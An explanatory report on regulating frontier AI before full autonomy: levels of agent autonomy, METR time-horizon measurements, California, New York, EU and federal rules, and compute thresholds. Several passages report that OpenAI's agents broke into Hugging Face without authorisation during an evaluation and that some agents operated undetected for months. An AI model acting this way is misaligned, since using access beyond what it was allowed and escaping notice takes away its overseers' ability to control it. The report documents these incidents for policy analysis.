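# Government Guardrails for AI Before Full Autonomy: Disclosure, Oversight and Accountability

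## What the rules are meant to govern, and the main laws and bills

Frontier AI regulation consists of the laws, bills, executive orders and voluntary agreements through which governments try to limit the dangers of the most capable general-purpose AI models. The European Union enacted its AI Act in June 2024. California's governor vetoed a demanding state bill, SB 1047, that September and signed a milder one, SB 53, a year later. New York's governor signed a comparable law in December 2025. Congress has passed nothing equivalent. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, compares nine such texts. It finds that all nine call for developers to write a safety plan, publish it, assess their models for dangerous abilities, and act against the dangers they find. The texts differ much more on which companies, models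 and harms to cover.

All of these requests depend on somebody being in charge. A company can report an accident or withdraw a model only if its staff know what the model is doing and can stop it. Under full autonomy they no longer can, because the AI system chooses and carries out long courses of action that no person approves, follows or can reliably stop. Systems can become autonomous gradually, and most of the practical questions about regulation arise before they are fully autonomous.

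### Degrees of autonomy

An AI agent is software, built around one or more AI models, that takes actions such as browsing the web or running code. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers design it to work without the user's involvement. The paper distinguishes five levels, each named after the user's remaining role. It illustrates them with a request for an economic research report, but a software repair shows the same progression. Suppose an online shop's checkout page crashes for customers with foreign addresses, and an engineer wants it fixed.

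1. Operator. The engineer hunts for the fault and decides what to try. The agent explains an error message or completes a line of code when she asks, and changes nothing without her say-so.
2. Collaborator. The two draw up a plan and divide the work, so that the agent reproduces the crash while she inspects the address database. She can edit the agent's code or take over its share at any moment.
3. Consultant. The agent plans and carries out the repair, and stops to ask about things only she knows, such as whether old orders must keep their format. She can pause it and request changes, but she may have no means of taking over the work herself.
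4. Approver. The agent diagnoses the fault, then writes and tests the fix alone. It contacts her when it is stuck (it needs a password, say) or before a consequential step such as putting the new code on the live site.
5. Observer. The agent finds the fault, repairs it and releases the repair. She can read a log of what it did, and her only control is an emergency switch that shuts everything off.

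Even the fifth level is not full autonomy as defined above, because the log and the switch remain. A system becomes fully autonomous when nobody can follow the log any longer or the switch stops working.

Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the model is. The same model could run at any of the five levels, and even a weak model can do simple sums unsupervised. This distinction is useful to legislators because it lets them regulate an agent's freedom separately from its ability. But it is a little optimistic, because the line between the fourth and fifth levels depends on a person paying attention, and an engineer who clicks "approve" two hundred times a day is not really overseeing the agent. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among their open problems, along with the difficulty of getting an agent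 to recognise which of its actions are consequential.

To determine an agent's level, they propose an "assisted evaluation". The tester first runs the agent without help, then adds approvals, then advice, then shared work, until the agent reaches a set success rate. The least human involvement needed to reach that rate determines the level. This is still a proposal, and none of the instruments below makes the five levels a legal standard. However, *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) already uses them to grade agents that organisations build for themselves, and cites the levels of driving automation as a precedent for a scale that regulators and industry can share.

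### How far systems have come

The best-known measure of progress is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. It comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays experts to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a logistic curve, which in its simplest form is

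P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a task takes a human, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, since the formula gives one half when t equals h. The horizon for 80% success is shorter, at h × 4^(−1/β). The horizon measures task difficulty, though it is often misread as the time a system can work unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

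Time horizons have risen steeply. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a short news digest, gives 2 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019), about 2 hours for OpenAI's o3 and about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks.

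METR responded on 20 November with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an account in MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities are still growing exponentially, having doubled about every four months. Models did worse on work that called for judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

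A statute that set a trigger at some number of hours would be affected by two weaknesses in time horizon estimates. Their values seem less reliable than their trend, and equal multiples do not represent equal increases in difficulty. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. However, counting failed human attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28–47%, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recomputed the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for the models hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going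 from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

Test tasks also differ from ordinary work. METR's tasks are self-contained and mostly have answers that a program can check, and METR likens its human baseline to a new hire or a contractor who lacks context. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research institute, and none met the standard the institute expects of an employee. Companies' internal records show a similar gap. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated that agents completed 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those lasting four to eight hours. By rough interpolation, agents succeed half the time on tasks of a little over two hours, compared with 12 hours or more on METR's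 tests. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such evidence that the famous charts mislead about both present ability and its growth. His case is good on present ability but weaker on growth, because the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled from March to October, and the figures depend on which tasks researchers choose to hand over.

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the term for a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. People still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour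 range had involved at least one human intervention. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the human researcher's role looks more like a consultant's than an observer's. OpenAI's description of its next target, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, also includes human supervision.

No developer claims full autonomy. OpenAI said in its November update that people are "still central" to AI development. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR, which examined Anthropic's internal data this autumn, learned that research there advances mainly with AI assistance and not through fully autonomous contributions, although METR saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and benchmarks, states that fully autonomous agents are "not yet in operation", though it relies on a 2025 source for this. People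 can still lose control of agents for a few days well before those agents are fully autonomous. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without anyone's authorisation.

### The vocabulary of the rules

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Legislators usually identify it by the amount of computation used to train it, because that is easier to establish than what the model can do. A frontier developer is a company that trains such a model, and a "large" frontier developer also has annual revenue above a threshold, often $500 million. Internal use means a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release. It matters because a model's developer is the first to work with it and possibly the first to lose control of it.

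California's law and the bills modelled on it define catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. This excludes harm that builds up through thousands of small events. The European Union also counts disrupted infrastructure, violated rights and environmental harm, as CSIS points out.

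A safety framework is a developer's written plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk, which it publishes voluntarily or because a law requires it. A model report describes a particular model's abilities, tests and safeguards; companies and statutes also call it a transparency report, model card or system card. When something goes wrong, the law may class it as a critical safety incident, which the developer must report to a public authority. An independent verification organisation is an outside body, licensed or recognised by government, that checks a developer's safety practices.

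Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building more capable AI systems with little or no human involvement. An emergency order is a government instruction to suspend or restrict a model at once because of imminent danger. Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. In the United States, a federal act could replace any of the states' AI rules with stronger ones, weaker ones or, for a time, none.

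### Promises, orders, bills and laws

The texts that news reports often call AI "regulation" vary enormously in legal force. Only conscience and reputation hold a company to a voluntary commitment, such as the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024 or the accord that the heads of six technology companies signed with President Trump in September 2026.

An executive order is an instruction from the president to the federal government. It can direct agencies and use powers Congress has already granted, but it cannot by itself create new duties for private companies. The next president can also revoke it, as Trump did with President Biden's order on AI safety. The order of June 2026 illustrates these limits. According to CSIS, the White House had considered a process that would hold back powerful models until developers had proved them safe. The order it issued created a voluntary arrangement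 for giving the government access to models before release.

A bill's text can change a great deal before it is signed. New York's RAISE Act initially required outside evaluation but lost that requirement before the governor signed it. California's legislators added a similar duty to SB 53 in July 2025 and later removed it. The leading example in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's survey, reported on 18 November that the bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties. It expires with the present Congress on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it and the president signs it. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), published on 4 December, found no clear consensus in Congress on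 what a final law should contain.

A law in force is the only one of these that a court or regulator can enforce against a developer today. A governor may sign a law long before its duties begin. "SB" stands for Senate Bill and "AB" for Assembly Bill, but people keep using these labels after a bill becomes law. SB 53, for example, is a statute, while other measures with similar names may never become law.

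| Instrument | Content | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Published safety frameworks and model reports, incident reporting, protection for employees who raise concerns | Law; signed September 2025, in force since January 2026 |
| California SB 813 | State recognition of independent verification organisations | Unconfirmed; a bill of the 2025–26 session, which lapsed unless the governor signed it by 30 September 2026 |
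| California AB 1405 | State register and rules of conduct for AI auditors | Unconfirmed; same session and same deadline as SB 813 |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety frameworks, and incident reports within 72 hours | Law; signed December 2025, takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Duties close to those of SB 53, plus compulsory third-party evaluation | "Recently approved" in CSIS's comparison, which runs to June 2026; start date unconfirmed |
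| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Documentation for all such models; risk assessment, mitigation, security and incident reporting for those with "systemic risk" | Law; by the Act's timetable, duties apply from August 2025 and the European Commission can fine from August 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Incident reporting, independent audits, continuing safety assessments, and emergency orders by the Secretary of Commerce | Federal bill; not law |
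| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | Framework for government access to models before release | Issued; companies take part by choice |
| White House Accord of 29 September 2026 | Internal and external auditors to assess safety | Signed by six company heads; voluntary |

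## The case for legislating early and the case for waiting

Governments faced the problem of when to regulate a new technology long before AI. The best-known statement of the problem is the Collingridge dilemma, from *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) by David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy. While a technology is young, a government can change its course cheaply, but nobody yet knows which of its effects will matter. By the time the effects are clear, industries and habits have formed around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

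Collingridge used the car as one illustration. A British Royal Commission in the 1900s thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. Dust was a real nuisance and the commissioners could do something about it, but they could not have foreseen what cars would later do to cities. Collingridge still saw a role for early control, and advised governments to prefer decisions they can easily reverse and to look actively for signs of mistakes.

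*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes a similar "evidence dilemma" for AI. Because AI changes quickly, a government that responds too soon risks entrenching ineffective policies, and one that delays may leave society vulnerable to serious dangers. Collingridge worried mainly about technologies that become too entrenched to change. The report adds that bad rules can become entrenched too, as companies hire staff to comply with them and other states copy them.

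### How far systems advance while a law is on its way

Suppose a proposal takes T months to become a binding duty, and time horizons double every d months. When the duty finally binds, systems can handle tasks that are longer by a factor of

2^(T/d)

If the law takes effect after two years and the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every four months, that length will have grown 64-fold by then. If it doubles every seven months, it will have grown about 11-fold. A bill drafted with a 12-hour model in mind would therefore take effect when models handle tasks of about 770 hours (19 working weeks) on the faster assumption, or about 130 hours (a little over three working weeks) on the slower one.

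AI legislation can realistically take two years to go from a first bill to a law in force. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and California had no frontier AI law in force until SB 53 took effect 23 months later. The European Union took longer. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal contained no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them after ChatGPT came out during negotiations, and those rules began to apply in August 2025.

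The calculation assumes that the doubling continues and that success on METR's tidy tasks carries over to ordinary work, which it does only in part. Task length is also a poor measure of danger, because the harm a model can do depends on who has access to it and what safeguards surround it. And many legal duties go out of date much more slowly than the calculation suggests. A law that requires developers to test every new model and publish the results applies just as well to a model with 64 times the horizon, whereas a law that lists particular dangerous abilities may be obsolete when it takes effect. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out any further doubling after the law takes effect, and statutes usually stay in force for years.

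Advocates of early action can cite the factor of 64 as a reason to start drafting now, while sceptics can cite it as a reason to expect that whatever legislators draft now will be wrong.

### Arguments for acting early

Markus Anderljung and colleagues, some of them employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, made the case for early action in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). The paper argues that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, so a developer may discover them only after release. Safeguards on a released model are hard to make reliable because users keep finding ways around them. And once somebody steals or publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), nobody can recall them. The paper therefore calls for governments to set safety standards, require developers to register and report, and give a regulator enforcement powers, possibly including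 licensing.

The spread of weights is Collingridge's dilemma in an extreme form, since control can go from easy to impossible in an afternoon. Advocates of early action lean heavily on irreversible harm of this kind. In its simplest form their argument is that an early law is worth having if

p × e × H > C

An early law is worth having if p × H × e is greater than C, where p is the chance of a catastrophe before a later law could take effect, H is the damage it would do, e is the fraction of the risk that the early law would remove, and C is what the law costs. To use invented figures, if there is a 5% chance of a $1 billion disaster (the threshold in California's definition of catastrophic risk) and the law removes a fifth of the risk, it is worth having if it costs less than $10 million. If the disaster is instead an engineered pandemic that kills millions, almost any administrative cost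 is worth paying, unless e is close to zero. Supporters of early laws talk mostly about p and H. Opponents have a stronger case when they talk about e, because lawmakers may target the wrong danger and leave the actual risk unchanged.

Governments also need time to become competent. In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed legislation on state certification of independent verification organisations and on standards for AI auditors, the subjects of SB 813 and AB 1405. Later that month he issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), partly to speed up this work. Even so, the order gives the responsible agency until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria and procedures for applications from these organisations. Nearly two four-month doublings will have passed by then. A legislature that acts only after a disaster will face a similar delay before it has inspectors.

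### Arguments for waiting

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against haste. They compare AI to electricity and the internet. A model's abilities can jump within months, but its effects on society depend on companies building products and people reorganising their work around them, which takes decades. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, so there is time to notice problems and correct them. They also warn that drastic measures designed for superintelligence, such as restricting who may build powerful models, would concentrate AI in a few hands and make society more fragile. They would rather strengthen defences that work whichever model an attacker uses.

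The incidents of 2026 complicate this argument. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's own evaluations, so the slow adoption of AI elsewhere in the economy gave no protection. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that this was a failure of computer security, which they recommend improving, but that reply narrows the case for waiting. Slow adoption is a good reason not to rush rules about how hospitals or banks use AI, but a much weaker reason to delay rules about what developers do in their own laboratories.

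The libertarian Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for building rules around demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms. This approach works well when the first demonstrated harms are small, but Anderljung and colleagues' point about model weights is that some may be large.

Another worry is that regulation protects the companies it is supposed to restrain, because much of the cost of compliance hardly varies with a company's size. A compliance team that costs $5 million a year would take 5% of revenue at a company with $100 million in revenue, but 0.01% at one with $50 billion. Legislators respond by exempting smaller companies from the heavier duties, which is one purpose of the $500 million revenue threshold. The largest companies also have not always welcomed regulation. Several of them fiercely opposed SB 1047, according to CalMatters'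 *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*.

Exemptions for small companies do not stop large ones from influencing the rules. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that the psychologist Steven Pinker, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares and others accused Anthropic, in a November statement, of lobbying for self-serving regulation. Governments and developers also draw on the same small group of experts. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of three leaders of the expert report that preceded SB 53, now works at Anthropic. His move is not evidence that the advice was biased, but a regulator that depends on so few people will find it hard to stay independent of the industry.

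President Trump's main objection concerns China. NDTV Profit's *Reining In Silicon Valley?* (2026) reports that in September 2026 he warned that additional guardrails could undermine the American lead, and wrote "Whoever wins AI, wins". The strength of this objection depends on how much a rule slows a developer down. Writing a safety framework takes a little staff time, whereas holding back a finished model for six months could decide a close race. The objection is therefore much stronger against compulsory pauses or approval before release than against disclosure.

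### Legislating to produce evidence

After vetoing SB 1047 in September 2024, Newsom asked Cuéllar, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley to prepare a report on what California should do instead. The resulting document, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), took no position on any bill. Anderljung and Narayanan both reviewed the draft, and the final version is compatible with both of their views.

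The report recommends "evidence-generating policy", which Bommasani and colleagues sum up as "trust but verify". If legislators do not know enough to choose detailed rules, their first law should make companies reveal what they know. Under such a law, developers publish their safety practices and test results, and outside evaluators and legally protected employees help expose false or incomplete claims. Accident reports show which harms occur. Legislators then use all this evidence to adjust the law's thresholds or write stricter rules.

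Supporters of early legislation also argue that legislators need not wait for observed harm, because simulations, adversarial testing and the history of other industries can provide evidence. They think early choices deserve particular care because these tend to persist, as the early design of the internet did.

Collingridge would probably have approved of a duty to disclose, since it is easy to impose and to repeal. But companies supply evidence only on the subjects the statute lists, and legislators need not act on what they learn. The Reason Foundation fears that the filings will become "bureaucratic sludge", and notes that California will not begin publishing anonymised summaries of incident reports until 2027. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that SB 53 gives the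 state no systematic way to check whether companies comply.

### California from 2024 to 2026

SB 1047 was an attempt to legislate early. It would have required the largest developers to assess their models' risks, adopt safeguards, submit to outside audits and be able to shut their models down. It would also have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, made developers more clearly liable for damage, and created a state board to oversee frontier models.

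In his veto message, Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not "wait for a major catastrophe" before acting. But he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He also argued that it could give the public a false sense of security while restricting useful innovation.

In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill also written by Wiener, which relies on disclosure. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, he said the law "does a little, not enough".

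The Hugging Face attack in July 2026 was an early test of whether *California SB 53* (2025) would produce the evidence the state wanted. The legislature's findings in the law list AI-enabled hacking and loss of control among the dangers that justify it, and the attack involved both. Yet *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the attack fell below the law's reporting threshold. According to CalMatters, the law requires reports only of incidents that involve death, injury or an actual catastrophe. SB 1047 might well have covered the attack, because its definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own initiative in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

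On 18 September 2026, almost two years after the veto, Newsom ordered state agencies to study several measures similar to those he had rejected. He asked for recommendations on placing independent evaluators inside developers' laboratories, having outsiders verify safety frameworks and risk assessments, requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, and adding loss-of-control incidents to those companies must report. The order imposed no duty on any company, although NDTV Profit reported in a headline that California had mandated a kill switch for all new models.

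It is not clear that Newsom should have signed SB 1047. According to the order, some agents worked undetected for months, and a shutdown switch doesn't help against agents nobody knows about. Outside auditors might or might not have noticed the weak containment earlier. The delay also had some benefits, since more of the industry came to accept outside evaluation and California used the time to design a system for certifying evaluators.

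But the events count against the hope that a disclosure law will supply the evidence for the next law. A series of public scandals changed Newsom's mind, and SB 53's reporting system was not designed to catch the most prominent of them. A law meant to produce evidence needs a low reporting threshold, since minor accidents are the ones a government can learn from without serious harm.

The recommendations arrived in November and include letting state officials order an emergency shutdown, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* reports that Newsom then said he had draft legislation and wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, before he left office. None of it was law when Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, urged the public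 to support it before the legislature returned on 7 December.

By then some people who worry about AI had come to believe that it was too late to legislate, because recursive self-improvement might begin as early as the summer of 2027. Hashim and colleagues call this defeatist and think the states can move quickly enough even if Congress cannot. Their view has some support from SB 53, which took effect only three months after Newsom signed it. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work on the recommendations from January. Others would slow the technology down. Irreplaceable, a new campaign group, wants to halt all frontier development, and its director told AP that a pause would give Congress time to write good laws.

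### The United Kingdom's postponed bill

Britain has put off AI legislation without ever quite deciding to wait. Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July, which set out the new government's legislative plans, repeated the promise in vaguer terms and named no bill. In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said he would legislate during the following year. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill until at least the summer, partly to stay in step with the Trump administration. In June it reported a further delay of at least a year, because Kyle now wanted a broader bill that also covered copyright. Two years after the King's Speech, the government had still not introduced a bill.

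Even without the bill, Britain's AI Security Institute, which the previous government founded in 2023, tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with their developers. This weakens the argument that a state must legislate before it can build expertise. However, the institute can test only what companies agree to show it, and Kyle wanted the bill to give those agreements legal force. The reported reasons for delay, American politics and copyright, also had little to do with the evidence dilemma. They may be good reasons to postpone a bill, but waiting on their account does not produce evidence about whether frontier models are dangerous.

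### Public opinion

In a September 2026 poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, 64% of American adults said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The share saying "too fast" was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The center interviewed 2,140 adults from a probability-based panel, online and by telephone, between 24 and 28 September. The margin of sampling error was plus or minus 2.9 percentage points.

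About eight in ten adults said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. About half said the same of promoting technological innovation, and slightly fewer said it of competing with China.

The poll took place during weeks of alarming news, but the news does not seem to have caused the worry. In February, months before the Hugging Face attack, the Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share at 63%. Pew also let respondents answer "not sure", and 16% did, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

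A person can think that AI is moving too fast and still distrust a particular law, or all laws. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* comes closer to the question of timing. In its survey, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, rather than too much or about the right amount. There is no majority view on who should regulate it. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 28% of voters said the technology industry itself should oversee AI, while 26% chose state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president.

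## Which companies and models the rules cover

A frontier AI law has to identify the companies it covers, preferably before their models can do any damage. Legislators use three kinds of trigger: training computation (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model), company size, and demonstrated capability (what the model can do when tested).

Capability comes closest to what legislators care about, but nobody can test it before the model exists. Computation is a cruder guide to danger, but developers can estimate it before training starts because they have to reserve the chips. Company size is a weaker guide still, and legislators use it mainly to spare smaller firms. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advise governments to be ready to replace the metric as well as the number.

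Adding conditions to a law narrows its coverage if a company must meet all of them, and widens it if meeting any one is enough. American legislators mostly require companies to meet every condition before the heavier duties apply, whereas in the EU either high computation or a decision by the European Commission is enough.

| Text | Computation | Company size | Other way in |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Above 10^23 operations for general-purpose models; above 10^25, presumption of systemic risk | None | The Commission can designate a model |
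| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | Above 10^26 | "Large" above $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year | None |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Above 10^26 | Over 36 months: "large" above $50 million in revenue with at least $1 billion in AI spending; "very large" above $5 billion with at least $10 billion | None |

### How the American and European lines differ

The American bills took their high computation threshold from President Biden's 2023 executive order, according to CSIS. If a high-end chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 100,000 of them would take about 29 days to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $140 million.

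The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the enacted form of SB 315, repeat almost word for word the definitions in California's SB 53, which Counsel Stack reproduces. These laws cover a developer as soon as it starts training a model above the compute threshold. A developer's revenue includes that of its affiliates, so a small laboratory in a high-revenue corporate group counts as large. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that all frontier developers must publish model reports and report critical safety incidents, while only large ones need a safety framework. New York exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges. Illinois encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving models below the threshold.

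The $500 million revenue figure came out of bargaining. SB 1047 had no revenue test. It covered models above 10^26 operations that also cost more than $100 million to train, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, *SB 1047*. New York's bill began with the same two conditions, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026). Under a cost test, models drop out of the law when chips get cheaper. In the calculation above, a one-third fall in the price of chip time would bring the cost to about $93 million and exempt the developer.

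SB 53 used company revenue instead. To meet opponents' objections, its sponsors raised the revenue cutoff from $100 million to $500 million and dropped all models below the computation threshold, according to the California State Assembly's *SB 53*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York then adopted the same revenue cutoff.

Revenue is a poor measure of what a young AI company can build. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, raised $2 billion in 2025 without having released a product. If such a company trained a model above 10^26 operations, the state laws would require it to produce model reports and incident reports, but not a safety framework. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) partly closes this gap by counting spending on AI development, though it keeps a revenue condition that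 works out at less than $17 million a year. A company with modest sales and enormous costs would therefore count as large under the federal bill but not in California, while one with no sales would still fall outside the upper tiers.

The EU's rules start at a much lower threshold. A model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text, according to the European Commission's *Learn more about guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Above 10^25 operations, the law presumes that the model poses systemic risk. The developer can contest that presumption, but must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or expecting to reach it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

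Far more models exceed the lower threshold than the higher one. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 by June 2025. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful exceed 10^26 even now. It also notes that the June 2026 executive order lets the director of the National Security Agency set its threshold.

### Estimating a model's training computation

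Outsiders usually estimate training computation with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. N counts only active parameters because many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token. For each token, training takes about two operations per active parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to run the model forward and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

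Training a model with 4 × 10^11 active parameters on 4 × 10^13 tokens takes 9.6 × 10^25 operations, just under the American threshold. Training it on 5 × 10^13 tokens takes 1.2 × 10^26, just over. The 25% increase in text would make its developer a frontier developer under the rules, though it would make little difference to what the model can do.

The formula covers only the main training run. All the American texts in the table also count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which the developer improves a model by rewarding good answers. The smaller run above is only 4 × 10^24 operations below the threshold. Generating a token and then learning from it takes roughly eight operations per parameter, so about 1.25 trillion tokens of reinforcement learning would put the model over the threshold. A developer can therefore finish its main run below the threshold and come under the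 law some months later.

The EU counts the computation used to generate synthetic data, meaning training text generated by another model, as PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains. None of the American definitions has a rule for it. Suppose a developer trains a model with 4 × 10^10 active parameters on 4 × 10^13 tokens. That takes 9.6 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU threshold. If a model ten times larger generated a trillion of those tokens, at two operations per parameter per token, the EU would add 8 × 10^23 operations, bringing the total to 1.04 × 10^25, just over the threshold.

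### Where computation misleads

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher", giving it much of the teacher's skill for a fraction of the computation. Under the American definitions, the student is a frontier model only if its own training exceeds 10^26 operations, which it rarely would. The EU also considers the original model, at least when deciding whether a distilled version is general-purpose, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). That works well when one company makes both models, but badly when a competitor builds the student by querying another company's teacher millions of times.

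Users can also get better results from a model by using more computation when it runs, for instance by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts at a problem. A threshold based on training does not reflect these gains. In December 2024 ARC Prize, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, reported that a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% in a low-compute setting and 87.5% with about 172 times the computation.

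Leading developers often keep their models' training computation secret, as OpenAI did with GPT-4 in 2023. The EU's notification rule does require developers to give the regulator the figure and the method behind it. New York will require large developers to file a statement listing their owners and contacts. The statute doesn't require the statement to include a computation figure, though the office that receives it may ask for more information. Outsiders who rely on guesses about N and D can easily be wrong by a factor of two, so they cannot tell whether a model like the one above is over the threshold.

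### How fast a fixed line loses meaning

Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computation. If the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years an ability that once took 10^26 operations takes

10^26 / g^t

Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of performance in language models halves about every eight months, which makes g, the factor by which it falls each year, a little under 3. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put g at about 4 in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, but called the number a guess. Fifteen months after Newsom signed SB 53, matching a model that was exactly at the law's threshold at signing would take about 2.5 × 10^25 operations if g is 3, or 1.8 × 10^25 if g is 4. Within about two years of signing, the computation needed would fall below the EU's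 threshold as well.

These averages may exaggerate how quickly small firms catch up. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tested individual innovations and found that much of the measured gain since 2012 came from changes that help more at larger scale, above all the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Small models progressed far more slowly than earlier estimates had implied, so a company with a hundredth of OpenAI's chips cannot rely on the formula alone to predict its progress.

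The largest developers keep using more computation. Crowell & Moring's survey of the Illinois law cites projections of about 30 models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Over time, a fixed threshold comes to cover many models that are ordinary for their time, while increasingly capable models fall below it. The FRONTIER Act would let officials correct only the first problem, because they could raise its thresholds but not lower them.

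### Regulating the company instead of the model

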